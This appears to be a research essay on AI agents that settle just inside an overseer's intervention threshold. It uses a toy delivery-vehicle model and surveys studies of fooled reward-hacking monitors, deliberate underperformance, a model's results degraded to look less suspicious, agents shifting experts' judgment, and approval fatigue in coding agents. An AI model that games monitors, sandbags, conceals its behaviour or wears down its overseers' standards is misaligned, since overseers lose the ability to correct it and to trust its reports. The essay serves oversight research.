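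All these results come from one small model and from loopholes that the researchers already knew about and could label. Developers who don't know what the loopholes are can't measure how many hacks their monitor misses. Larger models may find subtler ways around a monitor, but larger judges may be harder to fool, so it isn't clear whether monitors would catch more or fewer hacks at larger scale.

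### Working next to a correctly judged threshold

A model that exploits a monitor's mistakes differs from the vehicle at 30 km/h, whose overseer sees the speed correctly and chooses not to act. The judge would have flagged the hack if it had recognized it. Fixing the monitor's mistakes would therefore stop the exploit, but more accurate speed readings wouldn't make the vehicle slow down to 20 km/h.

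Screening with a perfect monitor is closer to the vehicle's case. Wong and colleagues used the true labels to drop every reward hack from training, and four of ten runs still ended in reward hacking. An answer counted as a hack only if it successfully replaced the tests and was wrong. The monitor therefore let through answers that replaced the tests but solved the problem, as well as failed attempts to replace the tests. In one run they describe in detail, these two kinds of answer came to make up most of what the model learned from.

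Screening probably encouraged this. Suppose the model solves 35% of problems, whether or not it replaces the tests. The average honest answer earns 1.55 points. The monitor removes successful hacks, so many of the remaining answers that replace the tests are correct solutions worth 3.5 points. Replacing the tests is then associated with high rewards, and the model does it more often. Eventually it does so on problems it can't solve, which is the behaviour the monitor was meant to prevent. In the smaller study, a penalty based on the true labels kept reward hacking close to zero.

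One run with a strict probe looks even more like an agent settling at a threshold. The probe flagged about 60% of the model's answers at first, all false alarms because the model never hacked in that run. By the end of training, it flagged almost none. On a fixed set of hacks from other runs, the share it caught fell from 89% to 48%. Wong and colleagues expected the change to stop there, since no penalties were left to drive it. The vehicle that starts at 40 km/h and slows only after an intervention likewise stops changing once the interventions end. In this run, though, the model's answers looked normal throughout, while the probe became less able to catch later hacks.

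On the biography task, a model could avoid hacking and still fall short of what the designers wanted. Wong and colleagues counted a biography as a hack if it was very detailed and less than 20% of its claims checked out. The best judge nearly eliminated such biographies, but on average only 32% of the claims in the resulting model's biographies checked out, compared with 49% for a model trained without the loophole. Some of the difference may come from the double reward for detail, which the monitored model still received.

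If a model had learned a monitor's threshold, the scores of its outputs might bunch just below the cut-off. Wong and colleagues report how often the monitors flagged outputs, but not whether the scores of unflagged outputs bunched there. Their examples from degenerate runs include scores of 0.03 and 0.14, far below the probe's usual cut-off of 0.48. One would expect such scores from a proportional penalty, which rewards lowering even a score that is already low.

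### Models that know about the threshold

Qwen3-4B did not write out any reasoning in these experiments, and nobody told it how the monitors worked. Its behavior was a habit shaped by rewards and penalties. A model that has been told about a threshold could work out what to do from the description, without any training on that threshold. If the delivery company announced that it would now intervene above 25 km/h, a vehicle that reasoned about the announcement could slow down before incurring any penalties.

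Explicit reasoning of this kind seems to be getting more common. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI found that during some of the training meant to improve their capabilities, o3 and newer models reasoned increasingly about how a task was rewarded, graded or overseen. The increase appeared in safety tests, capability tests and games.

In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would hold back if it believed high scores had bad consequences. They gave Kimi K2.6, a large open model, ordinary data-analysis questions. In one version, a note warned that the questions were a stand-in for dangerous capabilities and that evaluators would treat high performance as a sign that the model could sabotage research. Kimi deliberately underperformed on 43% of the questions with the note and on none without it.

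In its written reasoning, Kimi often dismissed the warning as part of a test. When it accepted the warning, it nearly always underperformed. Haroen and colleagues then trained it on invented documents that made the warning more believable, and its rate of underperformance rose to 96%. It still never underperformed without the warning. The model seems to have been reasoning about the stated consequences, because its behaviour depended on whether it believed them.

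The experiment doesn't establish that models do this on their own. Haroen and colleagues prompted Kimi to pursue and conceal a hidden goal, after a search of 13 open models found none that reliably concealed its goals under oversight. They also counted the questions on which Kimi held back, and that count doesn't show whether it aimed for a total score just inside a limit.

*Section 4b*, a set of online notes on the alignment assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a possible case without such a prompt. The model had gained improper access to the correct answers for a task and could have submitted a nearly perfect result. It submitted a worse one, still based on the unfair advantage, "so as to appear less suspicious". It had no stated cut-off, so it had to guess how good a result could be before someone became suspicious.

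## When is it harmful to work near the threshold, and does the threshold stay fixed?

Working just inside the threshold does no harm if the overseer has no preference within the tolerated region. In that case 29 km/h is as good as 20, and teaching the vehicle to prefer 20 would waste effort and might even make things worse. A 500-metre street takes 62 seconds at 29 km/h and 90 seconds at 20, so customers would wait longer for their parcels and nobody would be better off.

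A weak preference changes little here. If the overseer gained a tenth of a point per street from the agent driving at 20 instead of 29, and teaching the agent to do so took 50 points of effort, it would take 500 streets to make up for that effort. Many tasks are like this. Someone who asks a robot to put a cup on a table rarely cares where it goes, as long as it isn't about to fall off.

### Where the argument breaks down

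The overseer may lose more and more as the vehicle gets closer to the threshold. Suppose the loss in points is $(v-20)^2$, where $v$ is the speed in km/h. The loss is then 1 point at 21 km/h, 25 points at 25 km/h, 81 points at 29 km/h and 100 points at 30 km/h. This shape is plausible because braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a vehicle needs 2.25 times as much road to stop from 30 km/h as from 20 km/h.

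With this loss, a threshold of 30 km/h means that the overseer's penalty for taking over is 100 points. If the penalty were still ten, the overseer would step in at about 23 km/h. Slowing from 30 to 25 km/h removes three-quarters of the loss, which the overseer incurs again on every street.

Disturbances can also push an agent that works near the threshold over it. Suppose the vehicle learned to hold 29.7 km/h on flat roads, and after training the company sends it to a hilly district where its speed varies with a standard deviation of 2 km/h. It will be above 30 km/h about 44% of the time. If it had aimed for 20 km/h, the chance of being above 30 would be less than one in a million.

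With the squared loss, these variations add four points to the average loss at either target speed. They matter more near the threshold only because of what happens if the vehicle exceeds it. If the only result is a takeover, the overseer spends some effort, but if 30 km/h is the highest speed from which the vehicle can stop before a crossing, someone could be injured.

Finally, the threshold may be in the wrong place because the overseer reacts late, watches only part of what happens, or misjudges what they see. An overseer who takes a second to react to a vehicle gaining 7 km/h per second will take over at 37 km/h instead of 30. An overseer who watches only some of the streets may have no effective threshold. If they watch a random fraction $p$ of the streets, the vehicle with the speed bonus earns $60 - 100p$ points on average at top speed, compared with 30 at the threshold, so it does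 better at top speed when $p$ is below 0.3.

People who oversee AI agents often see little of what the agents do. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic's 2026 study of its own workforce estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half their working time to read everything their agents produce. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they still often approved at least one kind of agent action without a close look.

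### How the threshold can drift

An overseer who sees the vehicle at 30 km/h every day may come to regard 30 as normal and stop objecting to slightly higher speeds. Suppose the threshold rises by 10% of its current value in each round of training, and the vehicle with the speed bonus finds each new limit by occasionally trying a higher speed.

| Round | Threshold (km/h) | Overseer's original loss at that speed |
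|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 100 |
| 1 | 33 | 169 |
| 2 | 36.3 | 266 |
| 3 | 39.9 | 397 |

After three rounds, the vehicle drives a third faster and the loss, by the overseer's original standard, is four times as large. The intervention log would look much the same throughout, because the vehicle stays inside the current threshold. Each step is at most 4 km/h, so an overseer who compares each speed with the last sees only small changes.

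The threshold drifts this way only if the vehicle gains from going faster. A vehicle whose reward peaks at 20 never goes faster than that, so the overseer doesn't get used to higher speeds. A vehicle with no task reward might make a speed just under 30 seem normal, but it has no reason to speed up as the threshold rises.

The best-known account of drifting tolerance is Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which studies why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger tragedy* recounts that a second O-ring held each time, so NASA waived its requirements for the seals and kept flying instead of stopping to redesign the joint. In effect, NASA had come to accept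 a small amount of O-ring erosion.

Reviewers judged the latest damage against what the previous review had accepted, so the standard could move a long way without anyone deciding to move it that far. Vaughan, a sociologist, called this the normalisation of deviance. According to Psych Safety's summary of her book, she found that nobody had broken the rules and rejected the usual story that managers had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives.

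NASA's engineers had evidence from tests and a series of safe flights, but a series of successes is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If driving at 33 km/h injures someone on one street in 1,000, the vehicle's overseer has a 90% chance of seeing no injuries in the first 100 streets.

The NASA case supports the idea that conscientious overseers can become more tolerant without noticing. It doesn't cover an agent that exploits this, since O-rings don't respond to incentives. The vehicle with the speed bonus can earn more each time the threshold rises, so its overseer's tolerance could grow faster than NASA's did.

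### Agents that change their overseer's standards

An agent might also learn to move the threshold. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) gives a formal model of this, the Dynamic Reward Markov decision process. It replaces the single fixed reward function of an ordinary Markov decision process with a family of functions $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, where $\theta$ represents what the person currently values. The agent's actions can change $\theta$, so the same event can be good under one set of the person's values and bad under another.

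Suppose the vehicle's overseer at first loses one point on each street for every km/h above 20, but after five streets at 30 no longer minds speeds up to 30. The vehicle's reward on each street is half a point per km/h, minus the overseer's loss. Over 100 streets, driving at 30 instead of 20 earns it 500 extra points from speed. Whether that gain outweighs the loss depends on whether the loss is measured by the overseer's original standard or its relaxed one.

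| Standard used | Overseer's loss | Net gain from driving at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's at the start | 1,000 | −500 |
| The overseer's on each street | 50 | +450 |
| The overseer's at the end | 0 | +500 |

A vehicle that learns from feedback as it arrives uses the second standard, so it benefits from wearing down the overseer, whether or not it intends to.

Sticking to the overseer's original standard would remove this incentive, but it would also prevent the overseer from changing the standard for good reasons. If the city put up barriers between the road and the pavement, the overseer might sensibly decide that 30 was fine. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what an aligned agent should do when preferences can change. They find that each one either may allow undesirable influence or makes the agent too cautious to be practical.

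In the example, influence benefits the vehicle only in the long run. The vehicle gains five points per street but loses 50 over the first five streets, so it has a net gain only after the tenth. A vehicle that planned no more than five streets ahead would stay at 20.

Short-sighted training doesn't fully protect against this, though. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) study learners whose behaviour changes the data they encounter, such as a recommendation system that changes who uses it. The designers want the system to serve its users better, but it could also improve its score by ending up with users who are easier to please. Krueger and colleagues point out that this second incentive can stay hidden until someone changes the learning algorithm or how training is organised.

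For example, the delivery company might train 50 vehicles that each look only one street ahead, then copy whichever had the best total for the month. If one of them happened to drive in a way that made its overseer more lenient, it would have an advantage, and the company would copy that habit to the whole fleet.

Some recent evidence suggests that agents can influence the experts who direct them. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment by three Anthropic researchers, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin. Fifty experienced analysts used an AI agent to assess a fictional advice programme for farms. On four questions of method, such as how to measure productivity, the researchers had the agent argue for one of two reasonable options, picked at random. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected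 without any influence.

Analysts who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's argument switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed with them and 6% if it agreed. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments to explain their choices, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. An overseer whose standards shifted this way might not know it.

The effect on the analysts' final recommendation was weaker. 54% recommended expanding the programme when the agent favoured it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured something else. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that the effect on the overall recommendation wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis. It also points out that every option was defensible, so following a good argument doesn't suggest poor judgment. The researchers had also told the agents to argue for an option. The experiment shows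 that an agent can, in about an hour, change what experts accept, but it doesn't show that training would teach an agent to do this or that the changes would build up over months.

### Do people tolerate more as they gain experience?

Coding agents provide some of the best data on how supervision changes over time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve each command or file change, though they could turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent when they didn't like what it was doing. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a February 2026 Anthropic study of these choices. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, at about 9% of the agent's work steps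 compared with about 5% for new users.

According to Anthropic, experienced users interrupt more because they supervise differently. New users check each step before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If experienced users had simply become more tolerant, they would probably interrupt less.

But the interruption rate leaves out objections that users make by rejecting a request for approval. Suppose that in 100 steps a new user rejects three requests and interrupts five times, while an experienced user gets no requests and interrupts nine times. They object about equally often (eight and nine times). To find out whether tolerance has changed, we would need to know how bad the behaviour was each time they let something pass.

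Another possible explanation is that the agent has earned the overseer's trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, reports that interventions per session inside Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. An overseer with a fixed threshold would also intervene less if the agent made fewer mistakes. The study describes the rise in automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some of the rise may just come from users setting up the product the way they like it. The people who reach 750 sessions also chose to keep using the product, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

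A better test is to show people equally bad behaviour at different times. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, at some point in each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

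The agent's improvement can't explain this drop, because the planted commands were dangerous whenever they appeared. But the testers may not have become more tolerant either, since someone who clicks "approve" without reading hasn't decided that the command is acceptable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls this approval fatigue. It has the same effect on the agent as greater tolerance would, because nobody stops it.

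The testers worked in a test environment where nothing of theirs was at risk, and the study covers single sessions, not months. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its own product. In his 2026 post on the change, the software developer Simon Willison found the fatigue problem convincing. But he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the new mode resists malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

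Users' ordinary behaviour also suggests that they haven't become generally indifferent. They approve 97% of requests to run a particular action but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. The gap doesn't measure tolerance directly, because most single actions are routine and a plan offers much more to disagree with. Still, the rejected plans make it hard to read the 97% as satisfaction with everything the agent does.

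Some users have loosened the rules themselves. By June 2026, about half of those using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and for most of them the rule was broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests turned off. These settings change what draws an intervention, whether or not users would approve of each action if asked. The vehicle's overseer would do the same by switching off a speed alarm that rings too often.

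Anthropic responded by having a classifier, instead of the user, review actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the same planted commands, and its block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Such a monitor isn't subject to fatigue, but people still choose its settings and can relax them if it blocks too much.

A low intervention rate is also hard to interpret when the monitor is automated. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 decisions by its internal research and engineering agents. The agents may rarely do anything wrong, the monitor may miss a lot, or the agents may have learned what it lets through. Planting the same dangerous actions every few months would show whether the monitor catches fewer of them over time, but not whether the agents have moved closer to its threshold.

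## Does a safety margin keep the agent's behaviour acceptable?

If the vehicle is going to settle at the threshold anyway, the overseer can lower the threshold. Suppose the overseer starts taking over above 22 km/h instead of 30. The vehicle with the speed bonus slows to 22, and the overseer's loss on each street, $(v-20)^2$, falls from 100 points to 4. The 8 km/h between the two thresholds is a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the speed at which the overseer intervenes and the speed that is unacceptable.

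The vehicle may also keep a distance from the threshold without being required to, because its estimate of the threshold is imprecise. This takes less effort from the overseer, but the distance tends to disappear as the vehicle learns.

### Stepping in early

With the squared loss, the effort of taking over counts as 100 points, which is why the overseer used to wait until 30 km/h. At 23 km/h the loss is only nine points, so a single takeover isn't worth the effort on its own, but repeated takeovers can be worthwhile as training. If the vehicle needs 12 takeovers to learn the new threshold, the effort adds up to 1,200 points. The overseer then saves 96 points on every street, which makes up for the effort after 13 streets.

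The overseer has to keep this up, though. If the overseer goes back to waiting until 30 while the vehicle is still learning, the vehicle will go back to 30 too. An automatic alarm at 22 would probably be more reliable, because someone who has to act against their own inclination every time may well lapse.

With the stricter threshold, the vehicle still earns one more point for each extra km/h, so it gives up more points by complying. To keep it from driving at its top speed of 60 km/h, the penalty now has to exceed $60 - 22 = 38$ points, compared with 30 before. Suppose the penalty is 35. Under the old threshold, the vehicle earned 30 points by complying and 25 by driving at 60, so it complied. Under the new one, it earns only 22 by complying and still earns 25 by driving at 60, so it drives at 60.

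Early intervention also stops behaviour that the overseer could have tolerated, such as briefly reaching 26 to clear a junction, and it gives the learner fewer mistakes to learn from. In Spencer and colleagues' simulations, a very strict expert hardly let the car make any.

Safe reinforcement learning, the study of how to train agents without accidents, has a similar technique called constraint tightening. The designer has the agent maximize $f(x)$ subject to $g(x) \le B - m$ instead of $g(x) \le B$, where $m$ is the margin. An agent that would have settled at $B$ settles at $B - m$, and each unit of margin lowers its task reward by roughly the multiplier $\lambda^*$. For the vehicle, a margin of 8 km/h lowers the reward by 8 points per street.

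Designers usually tighten a constraint to allow for errors. If the vehicle's speed varies around its target with a standard deviation of 2 km/h, and the designer wants it to exceed 30 km/h at most 1% of the time, the target can't be higher than $30 - 2.33 \times 2 = 25.3$ km/h. This calculation doesn't include the overseer's preferences.

The overseer shouldn't necessarily set the threshold at 20 km/h, either. With a 100-point penalty and a standard deviation of 1 km/h, the vehicle aims 2.7 km/h below any known threshold, so it would aim for 17.3 km/h if the threshold were 20. To have it aim for 20, the overseer would need to set the threshold at 22.7.

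### When the vehicle doesn't know the threshold

Suppose the vehicle controls its speed perfectly but knows only that the threshold is somewhere around 30 km/h. We can describe its uncertainty by a normal distribution with mean 30 and standard deviation $\sigma$. At speed $v$ it earns $rv$ points and loses $C$ if $v$ turns out to be above the threshold, so on average it gets

$$R(v) = rv - C\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{v-30}{\sigma}\right).$$

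This is the formula for a vehicle with imprecise speed control, because only the difference between speed and threshold matters.

Driving 1 km/h faster earns $r$ points but makes an intervention more likely. At the best speed, the gain and the added risk balance:

$$r = \frac{C}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{v-30}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \varphi(z) = \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

Because $\varphi$ is symmetric, two speeds solve this equation, one below 30 and one above. The higher one is a local minimum, so the vehicle picks the lower one. Taking logarithms gives its margin:

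$$30 - v = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{C}{r\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}}$$

The table uses $r = 1$ and $C = 100$. The last column assumes the overseer minds slow driving as much as fast driving.

| $\sigma$ (km/h) | Margin (km/h) | Speed (km/h) | Chance of an intervention per street | Overseer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.6 | 13.4 | 4.8% | 44 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 19.8 | 2.1% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 25.1 | 0.7% | 26 |
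| 1 | 2.7 | 27.3 | 0.3% | 53 |

With $\sigma = 5$, the vehicle drives at almost exactly the 20 km/h the overseer would like, but this is a coincidence, because the formula doesn't include the overseer's preferred speed. Doubling the speed bonus would raise the vehicle's speed to 21.7 km/h, and a penalty of 1,000 points would lower it to 15.2 km/h.

If the threshold is a fixed number, the vehicle can also find it with little loss. Suppose it had been driving at 20 km/h and now drives 1 km/h faster on each street. On the eleventh street it reaches 31 km/h and the overseer takes over. Compared with staying at 20, it has gained 55 points on the first ten streets and lost 89 on the eleventh, a net loss of 34. Four streets at 30 km/h more than make up for this. A fleet would do better, because one vehicle could run the test and share the result with the others. Vehicles could also learn the threshold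 from old intervention logs. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the vehicle speeds up and triggers fewer interventions, so the log would look better while the overseer's loss on each street rose from almost nothing to 100 points.

More uncertainty doesn't always make the vehicle more careful. The margin is widest at about $\sigma = 24$, where the vehicle drives at 6 km/h. Beyond that, the possible thresholds are spread so thinly that an extra km/h adds little risk, and the vehicle speeds up again. Above

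$$\sigma = \frac{C}{r\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 40,$$

the added risk never outweighs the bonus at any speed. The balance equation has no solution, and the vehicle drives at 60. (With a top speed of 60, driving flat out already earns more from about $\sigma = 37$.) These last figures are rough, since a normal distribution this wide includes negative speeds. But an overseer whose interventions hardly depend on speed can't expect to influence speed.

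### Uncertain legal standards

Companies face a similar problem when a law requires "reasonable" care and nobody knows what a court will consider reasonable. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, Calfee and Craswell (1985) analysed how much care a profit-maximizing company takes in this position. Craswell and Calfee published a journal article on the subject, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, in 1986.

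In the working paper, the company chooses a level of harmful activity $x$, which brings it a benefit $B(x)$ and causes everyone else a loss $L(x)$. $F(x)$ is the chance that the court sets the standard below $x$ and so finds the company in violation. With a fixed fine $K$, the company maximizes $B(x) - K F(x)$. The vehicle faces the same problem, with the speed bonus as the benefit and the penalty as the fine.

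Uncertainty about how strict a court will be has two opposite effects on how careful a company is. The company may get away with a violation, which makes it less careful. But a little more care also improves its chance of escaping the penalty altogether, which makes it more careful. If a company in violation has to pay for all the harm it does, either effect can be larger. Calfee and Craswell show that the company may well take too much care even when the court is as likely to be too lenient as too strict. They expect too little care mainly where the ideal level of harm is close to zero.

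If the company pays only for the harm beyond what the standard allows, it always takes too little care. A slight violation then costs almost nothing, so the company has no reason to stay clear of the standard. The company's margin therefore depends on the penalty jumping at the standard. Likewise, if the overseer replaced the 100-point penalty with two points for each km/h above the threshold, the vehicle would drive at 30 km/h however uncertain it was.

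Calfee and Craswell also show that the fixed fine that leads to the right level of activity equals the marginal harm at that level divided by how fast the chance of punishment rises there. For the vehicle to choose 20 km/h, the penalty has to equal the bonus per km/h divided by how fast the chance of an intervention rises at 20 km/h. That penalty is 93 points with $\sigma = 5$ and 1.3 million with $\sigma = 2$. An overseer therefore can't realistically make up for the vehicle's growing knowledge by raising the penalty.

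Tightening the standard works better. In their model, a stricter standard generally makes the company more careful, though by less than the change in the standard. But if the company pays for all the harm and the chance of an even more lenient standard falls off steeply, a stricter standard can make it less careful. The vehicle's speed changes by the full amount, because its bonus per km/h is constant. If $\sigma$ has fallen to 2 and the vehicle drives at 25.1 km/h, the overseer can lower the average threshold to 25 km/h and bring the vehicle back to about 20 km/h.

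### Random and undisclosed thresholds

An overseer who wants to keep the vehicle uncertain gains little by just not telling it where the threshold is, since the vehicle can find a fixed threshold within a dozen streets. Companies learn too, and according to the law article *Probabilistic Compliance*, the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. A regulator can respond either by clarifying the law or by repeating that it is still ambiguous. The parallel is imperfect, because the article also finds that companies tend to comply more when uncertainty is lower, whereas the vehicle drives faster.

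A threshold is harder to learn if the overseer redraws it at random for every street, because past interventions reveal the distribution but not the next draw. With a standard deviation of 5, the vehicle will drive at 19.8 however long it trains, even if the overseer publishes the distribution. This fits the finding that a language model had difficulty exploiting monitors with random errors. But this works only if the agent can't predict the draw. It could predict a threshold that rises when the overseer is distracted.

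Drawing the threshold from a normal distribution around 30 has bad side effects. The overseer would stop the vehicle on about one street in 48 for driving at 19.8, a speed nobody objects to. On half the streets, the overseer would also have to allow some speeds above 30, if the vehicle ever reached them.

A better choice is to draw each threshold evenly from between 20 and 30 km/h. Each extra km/h above 20 then raises the chance of an intervention by ten percentage points, which adds ten points to the vehicle's average penalty and earns it only one. The vehicle therefore drives at exactly 20, and the overseer never has to stop it. This would even help with a vehicle whose reward depended only on interventions, since it would trigger them on 90% of streets at 29 km/h and on none at 20.

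With perfect control, the vehicle would drive at the same speed under a fixed threshold of 20 km/h as under the random one. But small errors trigger intervention less often under the random threshold, so a vehicle whose speed has a standard deviation of 1 km/h would aim for 18.7 km/h under it and 17.3 under the fixed one. The overseer also intervenes less often during training with the random threshold, since a vehicle at 25 km/h is stopped only half the time. However, the overseer still has to intervene at 21 km/h on some streets, when the loss is a single point.

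The main objection to random thresholds is that they treat identical behaviour differently. If two vehicles pass the same pedestrians at 25 km/h and the overseer stops only one, only that vehicle's customers get their parcels late. Random thresholds also make it harder for operators to tell whether a stop means something is wrong. If they can't predict when the agent will finish a job, they may stop relying on it, even though it behaves better on average.

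CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) reports that greater uncertainty of this kind harms firms when larger violations are more likely to draw enforcement, as they are here. In the full paper of the same name, Baker and Raskolnikov argue that this is why large corporations lobby for clearer standards and will accept less favourable rules in exchange for clarity.

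The delivery company should also prefer a clear threshold. When the threshold varies around 30 with a standard deviation of 5, the vehicle earns 17.7 points per street after the average penalty. Under a clear threshold of 22, it earns 22 points. The overseer, however, loses four points per street at 22 and almost none at 19.8. If anyone besides the overseer has to plan around the agent, a clear threshold with early intervention seems better.

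### A cautious blocker for Atari games

In an early experiment, *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train agents to play Atari video games without a single catastrophe. They defined a catastrophe as an outcome that the overseer considers unacceptable even at the start of training. A human watched every frame for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to take a catastrophic action, the human blocked it, substituted a safe one and penalised the agent. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the human and took over for the next 12 to 24 hours.

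The Blocker scores each action and blocks those above a cut-off. To miss as few catastrophes as possible, Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low cut-off, which also blocks many harmless actions, and raising it only until the agent can learn the game. The margin from a low cut-off protects against catastrophes that the Blocker scores slightly too low, but not against those it scores as clearly harmless.

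In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, it had to avoid shooting its own barriers. Both agents played well and had no catastrophes. The Pong Blocker also stopped an agent that had previously been trained to enter the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder. Losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, but dying at the right moment let the agent repeat that level and collect more points. The first Blocker prevented most deaths early in training, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. Presumably the Blocker had seen few examples like this. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its training labels, and the new version cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The agent still died,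 but 50 times less often than an agent without any oversight, which died at a rate of 0.005 per frame.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalizing catastrophes without blocking them, and the agent kept causing them at a low rate in all three games. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn by accepting it, so causing catastrophes wasn't a rational choice. Instead, the agent forgot the penalty because it was no longer penalized once it avoided the forbidden zone. Its chance of taking a catastrophic action at a given moment varied between one in a billion and 30%. When the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its most likely action, it stopped trying to enter the zone. So an agent that keeps well clear of a threshold won't necessarily stay clear while it is still learning.

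An agent that keeps its distance also gives the overseer little to learn from. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human's time as

$$\text{time per observation} \times \text{observations per catastrophe} \times \text{catastrophes needed}.$$

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes would take an overseer about 4.4 hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one attempt every 166 observations. Once the agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe zone, it attempted a catastrophe only once in about 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of watching.

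### How the guarantees depend on the threshold

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) prove how safe an agent will be after training, when nobody intervenes any more. Their method, SAILR, has a backup policy, such as braking to a halt, that can take over from the agent. SAILR estimates how likely each action is to lead to an unsafe state, and intervenes when the agent's action is riskier than the backup's by more than a threshold $\eta$. If the backup would probably fail too, SAILR lets the agent carry on, because a takeover wouldn't help. For the agent, an intervention ends the episode with a reward of −1.

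The guarantee, with one symbol changed to avoid a clash, is

$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le \bar Q(d_0,\mu) + \frac{\min\{\kappa + \eta,\; 2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon.$$

The left side is the chance that the trained agent becomes unsafe, with later failures counting less. $\bar Q(d_0,\mu)$ is the estimated risk of the backup policy $\mu$ from the start. $\kappa$ allows for a risk estimate that isn't cautious enough, and $\varepsilon$ is how far training falls short of the best possible result. If $\eta$, $\kappa$ and $\varepsilon$ are all zero, the agent is as safe as the backup.

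The threshold is divided by $1-\gamma$, as in *RLIF*'s theorem, because the agent may use up the tolerance at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a threshold of 0.0005 can add as much as five percentage points of risk, and a threshold of 0.01 can add as much as 100, which leaves no guarantee.

Wagener and colleagues also bound the cost of intervening too readily. Compared with any other policy, the trained agent loses at most

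$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P_{\mathcal G} + \varepsilon$$

in task reward, where $P_{\mathcal G}$ is the chance that the other policy would have triggered an intervention. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the most an agent can earn is 100 points. If the best policy would trigger an intervention 1% of the time, blocking it costs up to two points. Tightening the threshold lowers the risk in one bound and raises $P_{\mathcal G}$ in the other.

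One experiment with SAILR gave the agent a reason to push against the limit, unlike most robot experiments on interventions. A simulated point robot earned reward for circling at high speed, but had to stay inside a region smaller than the circle. SAILR calculated risk from the robot's distance to the unsafe area, so it intervened before the robot reached it. The robot earned more reward with fewer violations than robots trained with the standard constrained methods.

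The other experiment tested constraint tightening more directly. A simulated running robot had to keep one part of its body within a set height range, and a simple rule intervened at the edges of a slightly smaller range. The robot never violated the actual height limits during training, but it was consistently unsafe afterwards, when the interventions were removed. A version of the intervention that planned several steps ahead before deciding whether to act produced robots that stayed safe.

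Wagener and colleagues think the simple rule probably sometimes left the robot with no action that avoided an intervention. The delivery vehicle would have this problem if it turned off a main road at 50 km/h into a street with a threshold of 22 km/h. Even the hardest braking would leave it above the threshold for a moment, so it would get the penalty whatever it did and have no reason to prefer braking. An agent may also accept an unavoidable penalty if it earned enough reward beforehand. A wider margin can make unavoidable penalties more common.

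Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, use a threshold on expected reward instead of risk. A trained policy, the teacher, oversees a simulated car and takes over when it expects its own action to earn more than the car's by at least $\eta$. Let $J(\pi_t)$ be the total reward the teacher would earn alone, and $J(\pi_b)$ the total when the two share the driving. Then

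$$J(\pi_b) \ge J(\pi_t) - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\eta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\beta$ is a weighted measure of how often the teacher intervenes. In the driving experiments, $\eta$ was 1.2 and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so the last term could reach 120 points, six times the bonus for arriving at the destination. The guarantee is loose, and it covers only the shared driving.

The teacher also takes over when ten separately trained value estimates disagree too much about the car's action. This gives the car a margin in unfamiliar situations, where the teacher can't distinguish good driving from bad. Xue and colleagues found that using several estimates and penalising the step before each takeover both mattered a lot. The exact level of disagreement that triggered a takeover made little difference.

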